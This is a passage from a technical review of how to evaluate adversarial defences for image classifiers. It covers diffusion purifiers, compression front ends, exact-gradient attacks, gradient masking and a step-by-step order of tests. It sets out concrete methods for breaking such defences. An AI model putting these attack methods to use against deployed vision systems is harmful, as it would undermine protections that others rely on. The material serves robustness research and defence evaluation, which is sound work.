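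CLIPure-Cos appears to do almost nothing. Each of its steps adds a combination of the image's embedding and the blank caption's embedding, so the result always lies in the plane that contains both. The steps are so large that the embedding swings past the caption's direction and back. After ten steps it has returned to roughly its original direction, with some of the blank caption's embedding mixed in. The blank caption is about equally similar to every class, so mixing it in hardly changes which class scores highest. This is consistent with the measured accuracies. Across the 13 datasets, CLIPure-Cos averaged 73.45% on clean images and 3.56% under the Square Attack, compared with 73.48% and 3.61% for plain CLIP.

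In the original results, CLIPure-Diff scored 65.9% on a dataset of car photographs at a budget of 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255. This was a warning sign, because a larger budget cannot make the best possible attack weaker. Zhang and colleagues had attributed the increase to randomness.

The corrected appendix also has problems. One table still lists accuracies above 93% under BPDA. Another gives two adversarially trained models the same clean accuracy as CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets. On the car photographs, it lists 80.08% for all three, but an earlier table gives one of the adversarially trained models 37.9%. The code may have tested ordinary CLIP instead of these two models, so the claim that CLIPure-Diff far outperforms adversarial training under the Square Attack is unreliable.

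### Exact gradients without storing every step

Du and colleagues computed exact gradients for long purifiers with a technique called gradient checkpointing:

1. Run the whole purifier without building a graph, but save the image after each step and the noise drawn for that step.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the purified image.
3. Load the image from just before the last step, rerun that step with the saved noise, and backpropagate through it.
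4. Discard that step's graph and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original input.

Only one step's graph is in GPU memory at a time, so GPU memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes. The saved images accumulate in ordinary memory, but 1,500 of them take only about 18 megabytes when purifying one CIFAR-10 image. The method roughly doubles the computing time because it runs each step twice. Du and colleagues checked that its gradients matched those of ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

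They used these gradients to attack three purifiers in front of a WRN-28-10 classifier, on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The attacks ran for 100 steps and averaged 20 gradients per step. The table gives accuracy when the classifier averages its outputs over 50 purification runs.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD with identity stand-in | PGD with exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (continuous-time diffusion) | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
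| DDPM (diffusion in discrete steps) | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| Energy-based, smooth version | 84.51 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

With the identity stand-in, both diffusion purifiers looked far more robust than the adversarially trained WRN-28-10 networks mentioned earlier, which keep 55–61% accuracy at this budget. They looked considerably less robust when the attack used the exact gradient.

The result also holds on ImageNet, though the sample was only 100 images. At 4/255, the exact-gradient attack left DiffPure with 22% accuracy on a ResNet-50, compared with 40.93% in the original evaluation, which used the adjoint method.

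The 6.08% for the energy-based purifier needs a qualification. It applies to a version that Du and colleagues retrained with a smooth activation function. The original version scored 53.5% in their tests, close to the 54.9% its designers reported. The choice of activation matters because the Jacobian of one purification step is

I − (η²/2) · H

where I is the identity and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. If the energy network is piecewise linear, as networks with rectified linear units are, H is zero almost everywhere and each step's Jacobian is exactly the identity. An exact-gradient attack on such a network would be the same as the BPDA attack. The smooth version may therefore be more useful as a stand-in for the original, and one could test this by running the original on adversarial images made for the smooth version.

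The 35–42% accuracy that the diffusion purifiers retain may be partly real protection. It depends heavily on the diffusion model's training data, since a DDPM purifier trained on food photographs kept only 7.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack. These figures are still upper bounds on robustness, partly because EOT's averaged gradients can be a poor guide to any particular run.

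### Scoring a defence that changes its answer

With a random purifier, the classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts wrong answers. Some evaluators stop at the first wrong answer and count the attack as successful. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time on a purified image, and the evaluator checks it after each of 100 attack steps. The chance of at least one wrong answer is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even if the attack has not made errors any more likely.

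Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the final adversarial images and testing them again. They also retested DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, in this way. Its designers had reported that it left DiffPure with 46.88% accuracy, but the retest gave 61.57%. Du and colleagues' own attack, which uses Auto-PGD with exact gradients, left 42.75%. DiffAttack had looked nearly as strong as this attack largely because of how its designers counted successes.

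Averaging over many runs makes the accuracy estimate more stable. In three repeats on the same 60 images, scoring each image on a single run gave accuracies from 48% to 58%, while averaging 50 runs gave 55% to 58%. But averaging also changes the defence, and a deployed system that purifies each image once does not benefit from it. If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, a single wrong answer may be enough for the attack to succeed. The evaluator should therefore use a scoring method that matches how the system will run.

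### Why the identity suits JPEG but not diffusion

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how several front ends change a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression left most of the image's structure intact. Diffusion purifiers changed the image much more, so the identity function is a poorer approximation of them.

The mathematics of denoising gives a more exact reason. Given a noisy image y, the best denoiser in terms of squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced it. By a result called Tweedie's formula, this average is

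D(y) = y + σ² · s(y)

where σ is the strength of the noise and s is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. The Jacobian of D is therefore the identity plus σ² times the Jacobian of s. The identity stand-in drops the second term, which is the term that removes unnatural patterns.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that the strength of some pattern is normally distributed across natural images with standard deviation τ. The denoiser multiplies that pattern by τ²/(τ² + σ²). If σ is 0.2, it keeps 86% of a common pattern with τ = 0.5, but only 1% of a rare one with τ = 0.02. The identity stand-in treats both patterns alike, so the attacker wastes much of the budget on changes that the denoiser removes. The attack that skipped the G-filter's heavy blur had the same weakness.

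Wang and colleagues also tested how well attacks transfer between purifiers. They made adversarial images for a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then passed those images through other front ends. The table gives the percentage of 500 ImageNet-style images that a ResNet-50 misclassified at 4/255.

| Front end under test | Clean images | Attack on classifier alone | Short purifier, identity gradient | Short purifier, full gradient |
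|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

Against DiffPure, attacks succeeded four times as often with the full gradient as with the identity. The table does not directly test the identity as a stand-in for JPEG's gradient, because the attacker used it in place of the short diffusion purifier's gradient. The stand-in can also work fairly well against a diffusion purifier, as it did against SSNI. SSNI caused the fewest errors on clean images, so it may change images less than the others.

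Three earlier attacks designed for diffusion purifiers also did worse than the full gradient in this test. DiffAttack misled DiffPure on 60.0% of images, DiffBreak on 53.0% and DiffHammer on 47.2%. These results are weak evidence of how strong the attacks are when the attacker can use them on the target purifier directly. DiffBreak also limits a measure of visible difference instead of the largest change to any pixel, which makes the comparison less even.

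The weakness of the identity stand-in matters for *PurSAMERE*, whose purifier searches near the input for an image that a denoising model can reconstruct well from noisy copies. The search uses fixed random numbers, which the attacker knows, so the same image always gives the same result. This removes the need for EOT and simplifies scoring. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system had 85.68% accuracy on clean images and 69.08% after 20 steps of BPDA. On a smaller sample, accuracy was 67.9% after 200 steps.

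But both of these BPDA attacks used the identity stand-in. The purifier can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, farther than the 1.74 the attacker is allowed, so its output may not be close to its input. Taking more steps does not correct a poor stand-in. According to the paper, the search is hard to differentiate because it involves repeated optimisation and clipping. Checkpointing could probably handle both if the software keeps the second-order graph, since the search has only 232 rounds and clipping has a usable derivative almost everywhere. Until someone runs that attack, 69.08% is weak evidence of robustness. DiffPure scored even higher under the identity stand-in.

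*PurSAMERE* also quotes results from Liu and colleagues for diffusion purifiers whose random numbers the attacker knows. Three of the four versions kept 5–17% accuracy, and the fourth kept 39.16%. This suggests that diffusion purifiers keep some of their accuracy under EOT because the attacker doesn't know the random draw.

### When a shorter purifier gives a better gradient

Du and colleagues conclude that exact gradients are essential for evaluating these defences, and their results support this for the purifiers they tested. But an exact gradient through a long computation can also be useless. Räber and colleagues found this with a defence that applies JPEG compression 50 times in a row. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 69.92%. PGD at 8/255 reduced this to 67.92% when its gradients passed through all 50 rounds, and to 7.10% when they passed through only one.

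Both attacks used a smooth approximation of each round. Compression changes the image very little after the first few rounds, judging by clean accuracy, which was almost the same after 10 rounds as after 50. One round therefore approximates the effect of all 50 well, while a gradient computed through many approximate derivatives loses the information the attack needs. Even on a classifier with no JPEG front end, gradients taken through 25 rounds lowered accuracy only from 80.64% to 78.94%.

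A shortened diffusion purifier can also be a good stand-in, since a stand-in needs to remove roughly the same patterns as the target but doesn't need to run for as long. In the transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, increasing the short purifier from three denoising steps to five raised the success rate against DiffPure only from 63.6% to 64.0%, while the time per image rose from 2.3 to 10.4 minutes. Attacks that used a blur as the stand-in succeeded less than 8% of the time, barely above the error rate on clean images.

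Gradients from a learned copy of the purifier worked much worse. Räber and colleagues trained a network to imitate a diffusion purifier and used its gradients in BPDA at 8/255. The attack did not lower accuracy, which was 69% under attack and 68% without it, even though the experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours. They suspect that the copy could not capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

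Purifiers that need fewer steps are easier to evaluate properly. Nguyen and colleagues report that their diffusion purifier uses 29 steps and takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with about 47 seconds for the previous best method. They note that using fewer steps makes full backpropagation possible. They report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous record. However, they conjecture that their extra noise helps by misleading white-box attacks. If so, some of the improvement could come from giving the attacker worse gradients rather than from reducing the number of adversarial examples.

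### Compression models that invent realistic detail

The best evidence that a purifier can give some real protection comes from CRDR, which held up much better than Hyperprior in tests by Räber and colleagues. They credit the realistic detail CRDR adds. For example, a realistic codec might replace the texture of leaves with new leaf-like texture, removing the perturbation without leaving artefacts that confuse the classifier.

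CRDR has a setting that controls realism, which allows a comparison between two versions of the same network. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under a PGD attack that used CRDR's own gradient, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 |
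| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 |

The high-realism version's higher starting accuracy does not fully explain the difference. After 400 steps, it retained 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

They also tested an attack designed for this kind of codec, which takes its gradients from a version with a different realism setting. With ten steps at 4/255, it lowered the high-realism version's accuracy only from 35.88% to 34.50%. Another attack, designed to maximize the codec's distortion of the image, left accuracy at 55.67%. In these short tests, CRDR appears to keep most of its robustness under adaptive attack. However, running ordinary PGD for longer did far more damage than either adaptive attack.

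Räber and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that the remaining robustness is not due to gradient masking. With 400 steps, PGD reduced the high-realism version's accuracy to 1.30% at a budget of 16/255, so that version's gradients are clearly of some use to the attack. This does not show that PGD finds most of the adversarial examples at 4/255, where they are rarer and PGD may miss them if the gradient is partly misleading.

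The loss surface was no rougher with high realism than with low, but the standard deviation of the loss around an attacked image was above 0.3 for both versions of CRDR and only 0.05 for the classifier alone. Both versions may therefore mask gradients to some extent, and Räber and colleagues accept that some masking remains. As with JPEG, attacks on several successive rounds of CRDR worked better if the gradient passed through fewer rounds than the defence used.

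The gradients they compared also differed in the number of attack steps, with 100 for the learned copy and ten for the exact gradient, according to the settings they list. This makes the exact gradient's success against CRDR at 4/255 more impressive, but it also means that the adaptive attack with a different realism setting was never run for the 400 steps that made ordinary PGD so much stronger.

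Several tests could show how much of the 19% is real. The most direct would be to run the attack with different realism settings for 400 steps and many random restarts, which mattered greatly for the sparsifying front end. Averaging gradients over nearby images could smooth out the rough loss surface. A gradient-free attack would also help, since these codecs are deterministic and so would not disrupt it. The study included no gradient-free attacks and did not measure how much results varied between random seeds.

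These tests are practical for CRDR, which processes 100 images in about 1.5 seconds. A diffusion purifier in the same comparison took over an hour. Räber and colleagues attacked a weaker, nine-step version of it at 8/255 with full gradients, and took two days on two A100 GPUs to attack 64 images, all of which the purifier had initially classified correctly. Late in the attack, it classified an average of 28.1% correctly at each step, and only 14.1% had never been misclassified. At that speed, attacking all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take one GPU more than eight years.

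## How FGSM and PGD compare, and how to tell hidden gradients from robustness

It is still unclear how much of the 19% accuracy that CRDR kept under attack reflects real robustness, and the same question arises for any defence that an attack fails to break. An evaluator can't count the adversarial examples an attack missed, but if two attacks give contradictory results, at least one of them must have missed some. The best-known case is when FGSM does more damage than PGD.

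### Both attacks on the ripple

The rippled front end from earlier, g(x) = x + 0.005 · sin(400x), is simple enough that we can work out exactly what each attack does. Suppose the loss rises with g, the budget is 8/255 (about 0.0314) and a pixel starts at x = 0. The slope there is 3, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full budget. This moves it across almost exactly two ripples and raises g by 0.0313, the largest increase possible within the budget.

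PGD with small steps starts in the same direction as FGSM but stalls. The slope 1 + 2cos(400x) first reaches zero at x ≈ 0.0052. Just past that point g decreases, so the gradient changes sign and the next step moves the pixel back. PGD then oscillates around this peak, where g is about 0.0096, and achieves less than a third of FGSM's gain.

At x = 0.055 the slope is −1. FGSM lowers the pixel by the full budget, and g falls by 0.0315. Small-step PGD also lowers the pixel, but only as far as the nearest peak, raising g by 0.0017. In the table, PGD keeps the best point it has visited, including the starting point.

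| Attack | Change in g from x = 0 | Change in g from x = 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +0.0313 | −0.0315 |
| PGD, steps of 0.0005 | +0.0095 | +0.0017 |
| PGD, steps of 1/255 | +0.0089 | +0.0011 |
| PGD, steps of 2/255 | +0.0079 | 0 |
| PGD, steps of 4/255 | +0.0313 | 0 |
| FGSM, averaged gradient or identity stand-in | +0.0313 | +0.0315 |
| Best permitted change | +0.0313 | +0.0332 |

When pixel values are evenly spread across an image, FGSM has the right sign for two thirds of the pixels and the wrong sign for the rest, so its average gain is a third of ε, or 0.0105. Small-step PGD averages about 0.0069, because it moves each pixel no further than the nearest peak. FGSM would therefore do about 50% more damage than PGD.

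### What restarts, larger steps and better gradients change

Larger steps help only if their size suits the spacing of the ripples. A step of 2/255, a common choice for this budget, moves the pixel from x = 0 to a point half a ripple away, where the slope is −1, and the next step moves it back. After ten steps the pixel is back where it began, so software that returns the last point instead of the best one would report no change. A step of 4/255 spans almost a whole ripple, so every step lands on the same slope as the one before, and PGD repeats FGSM's moves, including the wrong ones from x = 0.055.

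Random restarts work well for a single pixel. From x = 0, about one random start in twelve lands beyond the last dip, where PGD can climb to the edge of the budget, so 20 restarts would find the best change about 82% of the time. Restarts help much less with a whole image because each one draws starting values for all the pixels at once, and any start will be good for some pixels and bad for others. With 3,072 equally important pixels, a single random start gains just under 0.007 per pixel on average, and the best of 100 gains less than 0.008.

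Averaging the gradient over nearby images removes the ripple itself. The average slope over a window from x − r to x + r is

1 + 2cos(400x) · sin(400r)/(400r)

which is positive for every x once r exceeds about 0.0047. At r = 2/255 it is almost exactly 1 everywhere. An attacker would estimate it from random samples, and 20 samples give the right sign more than 99% of the time.

The identity stand-in sets the slope to 1 without sampling. It works here because the output stays close to the input, which is also why it works on the front end that Boytsov and colleagues trained. With either gradient, FGSM gains 0.0315 from x = 0.055, about 95% of the best possible gain.

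### Why a reversal suggests a failed search

PGD can reach any perturbation that FGSM can make within the same budget. If the gradients are accurate and PGD takes enough steps of a reasonable size, it should therefore do at least as much damage as FGSM, apart from small random differences. Athalye and colleagues note that when a one-step attack does better, the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local optimum. FGSM has then found adversarial examples that PGD missed, so the result doesn't count as evidence for the defence.

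PGD can do less damage than FGSM because of its settings, even when the gradients are fine. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this weaker performance on small neural networks that detect phishing pages and network intrusions, with no front end. To find out why, they kept PGD at ten steps and varied the step size. They scored each attack by the network's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each input feature. On the intrusion data, average accuracy was 71.3% under FGSM. Under PGD, it was 76.1% with steps of 0.01, 72.4% with steps of 0.02 and 67.9% with steps of 0.05.

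Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, a third of the largest budget, which is enough to explain the reversal. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute it to the projection, which they say stops PGD from reaching the edge of small budgets, but the projection leaves a pixel or feature at the edge when a step overshoots it. They also describe the effect as specific to their kind of data, but short steps weaken PGD on images too. They recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, which is barely enough, as the weakest test of the sparsifying front end showed.

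A fair comparison also requires both attacks to use the same budget and to differentiate through the whole system. The main experiments in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* did not meet both requirements.

### Curvature close to the image

FGSM can also fail where PGD succeeds because the loss curves sharply near the image, as in the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against one-step attacks. FGSM computes its only gradient in that region, while PGD moves away and computes the gradient again.

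On an ordinary Inception v3, a one-step attack towards the least likely class reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on an adversarially trained copy. The one-step and iterative perturbations also pointed in less similar directions on the trained copy, where their cosine similarity was 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary network.

They then used half of the budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from the new point. This raised the trained copy's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a first step along the gradient at the original image helped less than a random one. The random step also strengthened the one-step attack on the ordinary network, raising the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, so such an improvement does not by itself indicate masking. On that network, however,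 two gradient steps produced an even higher error rate of 86.3%.

*Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) followed a ResNet-18 through 50 epochs of training on FGSM examples. The model's accuracy under PGD attack dropped suddenly, just as the curvature of its loss jumped.

PGD does more damage than FGSM in these networks, as expected, even though the gradient at the image is masked. A very wide gap between the two attacks is therefore a reason to doubt the FGSM figure. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network against the attack with the random step. The network classified over 90% of that attack's examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those from 20 steps of PGD.

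### The other symptoms and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list four more symptoms of masked gradients, and warn that the list may not cover every case.

One sign of hidden gradients is that black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks. An attacker who has the gradients can still run a black-box attack, so having them can't be a disadvantage. If a gradient-free or transferred attack beats PGD, PGD was using poor gradients or poor settings.

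When the gradient-free attack loses, the result is much less informative, because the attack may have a weakness of its own. Rajhans and Khawarev tested two such attacks on XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its output is constant between thresholds, like that of a rounding front end. ZOO, which estimates slopes from finite differences, left 98.0% average accuracy on the phishing data, almost the same as the clean accuracy of 98.1%. The Square Attack, which makes larger changes, left 36.2%. It used 150 queries per example, compared with 980 for ZOO, and giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. The results come from single runs on 300 examples, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

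Agreement between PGD and finite differences would be misleading on a rounding front end, since both would measure a slope of zero. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) relies on similar agreement between attacks to conclude that its rounding defence is genuinely robust. Gradient-free and black-box attacks succeeded against it 18.7–31.5% of the time, and gradient attacks 31.2–37.2% of the time. This makes severe masking less likely, but a weak gradient-free attack can succeed less often than a gradient attack even if the gradients are poor.

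Another symptom of hidden gradients is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random noise is such a weak attack that its success would be strong evidence of hidden gradients. For a linear classifier with 3,072 equally weighted inputs, randomly changing each input by +ε or −ε moves the score, in the best of 100,000 tries, about 8% as far as the best attack does. Random sampling therefore succeeds only on images that a good attack could flip with about a twelfth of the budget, so its failure is almost no evidence of robustness.

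One of the remaining two symptoms is that an attack succeeds less often as its budget grows, even though a larger budget only adds options. The other is that its success rate stays below 100% even when the budget lets the attacker replace the whole image.

Räber and colleagues used PGD's success at a large budget as evidence against masking in CRDR. This is reasonable evidence that the gradient is not useless, but the test can miss partial masking. FGSM on the ripple gains about a third of what an accurate attack would at almost any budget, so at 24/255 it does as much damage as an accurate attack does at 8/255. Accuracy would keep falling as the budget grew and eventually reach zero, so neither symptom would appear, even though the accuracy measured at 8/255 would be much too high.

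### Ballot classifiers: masking with no front end

The ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues studied clearly show both budget symptoms. They had no front end or other defence, but softmax saturation often made their cross-entropy gradient exactly zero.

Mahmood and colleagues counted how often the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD, on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clear examples, it was zero for all 1,000. For a small convolutional network trained on the same data, it was zero for all the filled bubbles and none of the blank ones. It was never zero for a linear classifier.

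The table gives robust accuracy under Auto-PGD for four classifiers that also saw ambiguous marks in training. "Difference" means the attack used the difference between the two scores as its loss.

| Classifier | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| | Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
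| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| | Difference | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Small convolutional network | Cross-entropy | 100 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| | Difference | 100 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear classifier | Cross-entropy | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |
| | Difference | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |

When the attack uses cross-entropy loss, the ResNet-20 appears to become more robust as the budget grows. At 4/255 it kept 16.8% accuracy, close to the 17.9% of bubbles whose gradient was zero at the first step of PGD. Accuracy probably rises because larger budgets allow larger random starts and first steps, which move more images into regions where the softmax is saturated. Mahmood and colleagues point out that a random start does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can still be zero afterward.

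The VGG-16 results show that some figures can still be valid when a model fails the unlimited-budget test. The model's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from zero at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255, so the attack was clearly failing at the larger budget. But at budgets up to 64/255, the two losses give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other.

Accuracy can also plateau without masking. The linear classifier's accuracy stayed at about 50% from 4/255 to 32/255 under both losses, although its gradient gives the exact worst case. At 4/255, the attack already made the classifier read every blank bubble as marked, but it needed a larger budget to make the classifier misread filled bubbles. Splitting accuracy by class makes this kind of plateau easy to recognise.

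### A defence that passes the checks

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* proposes A3, a module inside the network that rescales its internal signals. The paper checks for masking in three ways. Accuracy fell as the number of PGD steps rose from 1 to 200 and as the budget rose from 2/255 to 64/255, and the Square Attack lowered accuracy less than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with and without the module.

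| Attack | Without A3 | With A3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 84.37 | −0.67 |
| FGSM | 56.96 | 62.43 | 5.47 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12 | 58.66 | 9.54 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51 | 57.01 | 9.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 30 steps | 48.19 | 52.33 | 4.14 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 47.28 | 3.00 |

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack rank in the expected order, and the results don't resemble the ballot results. But the module's benefit shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares scores directly instead of using cross-entropy, did slightly less damage than 100-step PGD to the network without A3, but nearly five points more to the network with A3, in fewer steps. The module probably makes the cross-entropy gradient less useful. None of the three checks could detect this because each compared attacks on one network without changing the loss.

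The 3.0 points may be real, but AutoAttack was not designed for this module. The module adds random noise when selecting which signals to rescale. If it also does this at test time, the noise would hamper the Square Attack, and that attack's poor result would be weak evidence against masking.

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) acknowledge masking more openly. Their method replaces any internal value in an adversarially trained network that is close to its channel's average with that average, which makes the derivative zero there. Because this masks the gradient, they also ran black-box attacks and an adaptive attack that knew where the replacements occur. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy only slightly, and they report that the network remained more robust than the original.

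A defence can therefore mask gradients and still provide some real protection. Here the gain under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is small, from 73.71% to 75.28%, so even slight masking could account for much of it. Amini and colleagues also chose the width of the band of values to replace by searching for the best robust accuracy. If the attack used in that search relies on masked gradients, the search can favour the width that masks them most.

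Each of these tests compares particular attacks, so it can miss a weakness that they all share, because such a weakness leaves their order unchanged. On the ripple, PGD with steps of 4/255 does as much damage as FGSM, and the damage grows with the budget, yet both attacks get only a third of the available gain. All four attacks in AutoAttack also did little damage to one of Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles, even though it was highly vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

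A network can have informative gradients and still not be robust. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on perturbations made for other networks. This made the gradients informative again, since an attack with two gradient steps now worked better than one with a random step followed by a gradient step. But white-box iterative attacks still fooled these networks about as often as before.

Software can automate some of this checking. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six indicators computed while a gradient attack runs, each linked to a way the attack can fail and to a remedy. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that deals with masking in deterministic, random, multimodal and agent systems. It also cites evidence that masking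 can depend on a training method's settings, so a finding of no masking in one version of a defence may not hold for the next.

### An order of tests for a new front end

Starting with the cheapest tests makes sense, because a failure early on shows what to repair before the expensive attacks begin.

1. Inspect the gradient. Confirm that it passes through both the front end and the classifier, count the entries that are exactly zero, and replace the gradient with random noise. If the attack works as well with noise, the gradient is useless.
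2. Run FGSM and PGD with the same budget and the same loss. Let PGD's steps add up to at least twice the budget, keep the best point from each run, and repeat both attacks with a loss based on score differences.
3. Raise the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, then raise the budget until the attacker can replace the whole image. Look at each class separately if accuracy levels off.
4. Change the gradient. Compare the exact one with an average over nearby images, the identity stand-in, a smooth or shortened version of the front end, and the gradient of the classifier alone. If the front end is random, average over its draws as well.
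5. Run a gradient-free attack that makes changes of substantial size, such as the Square Attack, and transfer perturbations from other networks. For a random front end, average the scores over repeated queries.
6. Design an attack for this particular front end, using whatever the earlier tests revealed, and count an image as robust only if it survived every attack. Where the front end rounds its values, also try to prove for individual images that no permitted change can alter the prediction.
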